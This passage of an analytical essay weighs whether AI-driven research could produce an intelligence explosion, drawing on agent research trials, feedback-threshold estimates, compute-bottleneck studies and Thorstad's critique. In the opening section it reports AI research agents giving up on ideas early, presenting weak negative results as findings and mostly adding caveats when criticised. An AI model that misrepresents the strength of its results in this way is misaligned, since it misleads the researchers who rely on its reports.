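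Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for graphics chips. The original researchers then reviewed the results.

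They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and presented weak negative results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

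Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. This is some evidence against the idea that more computing power leads to better algorithms, because the agents already had more of it than they knew how to use. They lacked judgement about which experiments were worth running.

The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. It is also unclear how far progress in AI depends on open-ended questions. A company may gain a lot from agents that only improve things a program can measure, such as training speed. Agents have already beaten expert results on narrow tasks of this kind. Google's AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut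 the training time of a language model by 1%, a small but useful saving.

### When each gain makes the next one easier

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at everything could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. It would follow only if the machines improved faster than the research became harder. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake rests on the same growing difficulty, but in Good's scenario the researchers improve too.

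Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling improves the AI researchers enough to double the speed of research. How long each later doubling takes then depends on how much more work it requires than the one before.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the first four doublings (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Progress accelerates |
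| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays exponential |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows |

The times in the first row add up to no more than 48 months however many doublings there are, so the calculation gives infinitely many doublings within four years. Some physical or economic limit would prevent this, but progress could be very fast before then. Without more people or chips, progress can keep up its pace only if each gain makes it possible to achieve the next in the same time or less.

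*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this condition as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. AI could improve quickly without being in the self-amplifying state, for example because companies are buying more chips. It could also enter that state before anyone sees an acceleration. The steady record of the past two years therefore doesn't rule out that the feedback is close to the self-amplifying threshold.

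In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues estimated the threshold from published figures. Their calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research effort has also about tripled. Over the long run, 1% more effort therefore gives about 1% more efficiency.
2. Making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Capabilities Index.
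3. The feedback sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate were right and the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point would raise productivity by only about 9%. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become about nine times as productive.

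Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. Faster work also doesn't raise research output in proportion, because research needs chips as well as people.

But the first step of the calculation is uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in his Epoch AI essay, and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%. The fourfold figure would then exceed the threshold, but METR's figures would not. The economists' conclusion that progress is not yet sustaining itself is probably right, but it depends on numbers that only the companies could supply. The economists also expect each point on the index to become more valuable as models improve. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running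 coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They avoided using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for a fully automatic process.

The feedback could also produce a spurt that soon ends. Suppose AI agents improve only the low-level code that runs on chips, and this code already uses half of a chip's capacity. Even perfect code could then only double the speed. Agents seem likely to help most with such easily measured work and least with new designs, where a fair test is expensive. Progress could accelerate on measurable tasks like mathematics and programming while other abilities improved at the old rate.

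### Whether experiments hold research back

A thousand AI researchers with the same ideas and no chips to test them on would achieve little. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, the computing power available for experiments sets a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are.

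The table shows what would happen with a thousand times as many equally good researchers and the same computing power, if the standard formula gives the two inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330-fold |
| 1 | about 32-fold |
| 0.89 | about 16-fold |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more computing power per employee, which implied an elasticity of 2.58. This result suggests that software alone could produce a rapid acceleration.

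Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest models, because a test on a small model may not show what works on a large one. An experiment of that size became more expensive over the period, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers without extra chips would contribute nothing. An explosion would then require progress to have been accelerating already with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

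The data, 27 yearly observations, are too weak to decide between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The first estimate is also uncertain, since one check with different chip prices lowered it to 0.89, below the threshold.

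The transformer and Chinchilla give some support to the second estimate, since both depended on large experiments. But better researchers might learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If experiments a thousandth of the size were enough, the same chips could run a thousand times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle the question by randomly varying how much labour and computing power teams get, or more cheaply by asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice as many researchers or twice as many chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, the newest form of the claim becomes circular, because computing power would supply automated researchers who need still more computing power to find anything.

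### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks a long acceleration is unlikely even if AI reaches human level. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its best-known defenders offer very little.

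He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Bottlenecks described by Amdahl's law would also slow progress. Energy, factories and the size of atoms set physical limits. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, as Thompson and colleagues found for chess and weather forecasting.

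Thorstad then examines two arguments for an explosion. David Chalmers supported the claim that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence by pointing to how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing is no evidence that the pattern would last through many rounds of improvement. Nick Bostrom described a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. The model assumes that improvement becomes easier as the system becomes more intelligent, which Bostrom justified partly by the steady pace of Moore's law. But the semiconductor industry kept up that pace only by increasing its research effort about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

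This is a good answer to Bostrom, but the same figure can support the other side. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If each doubling had doubled the amount of research, the doublings would have come faster and faster. They didn't, because better chips do not design their own successors. The dispute is over whether better AI systems would, and diminishing returns alone can't settle it.

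Thorstad's argument from performance depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one, so when ratings grow linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published later, is a reasonable candidate. At a doubling every four months, it grows eightfold a year, faster than training compute. But it covers mainly software tasks with clear results, and a system with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as intelligent.

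In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues against a similar claim, that AI must remain weak because many problems become much harder as they grow. He thinks a small advantage in intelligence can have a disproportionate effect, and that an AI can also use more resources. This weakens the argument that diminishing returns will keep AI weak, but it does not show that the returns would be large enough to sustain an intelligence explosion.

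*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a more limited forecast than the one Thorstad attacks. It gives a probability of about 60% that an explosion driven by software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Such a jump would not require growth to continue indefinitely, and Forethought expects the process to fizzle out. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not prevent progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objections are much stronger against decades of accelerating growth than against one unusually fast year.

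Other forecasters were more cautious. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, gave a median of 8%. These forecasts differ less from Forethought's 60% than they seem to, because both groups answered a year before Anthropic and OpenAI published their latest figures on automated research, and Forethought was estimating how large an explosion would be if one happened.
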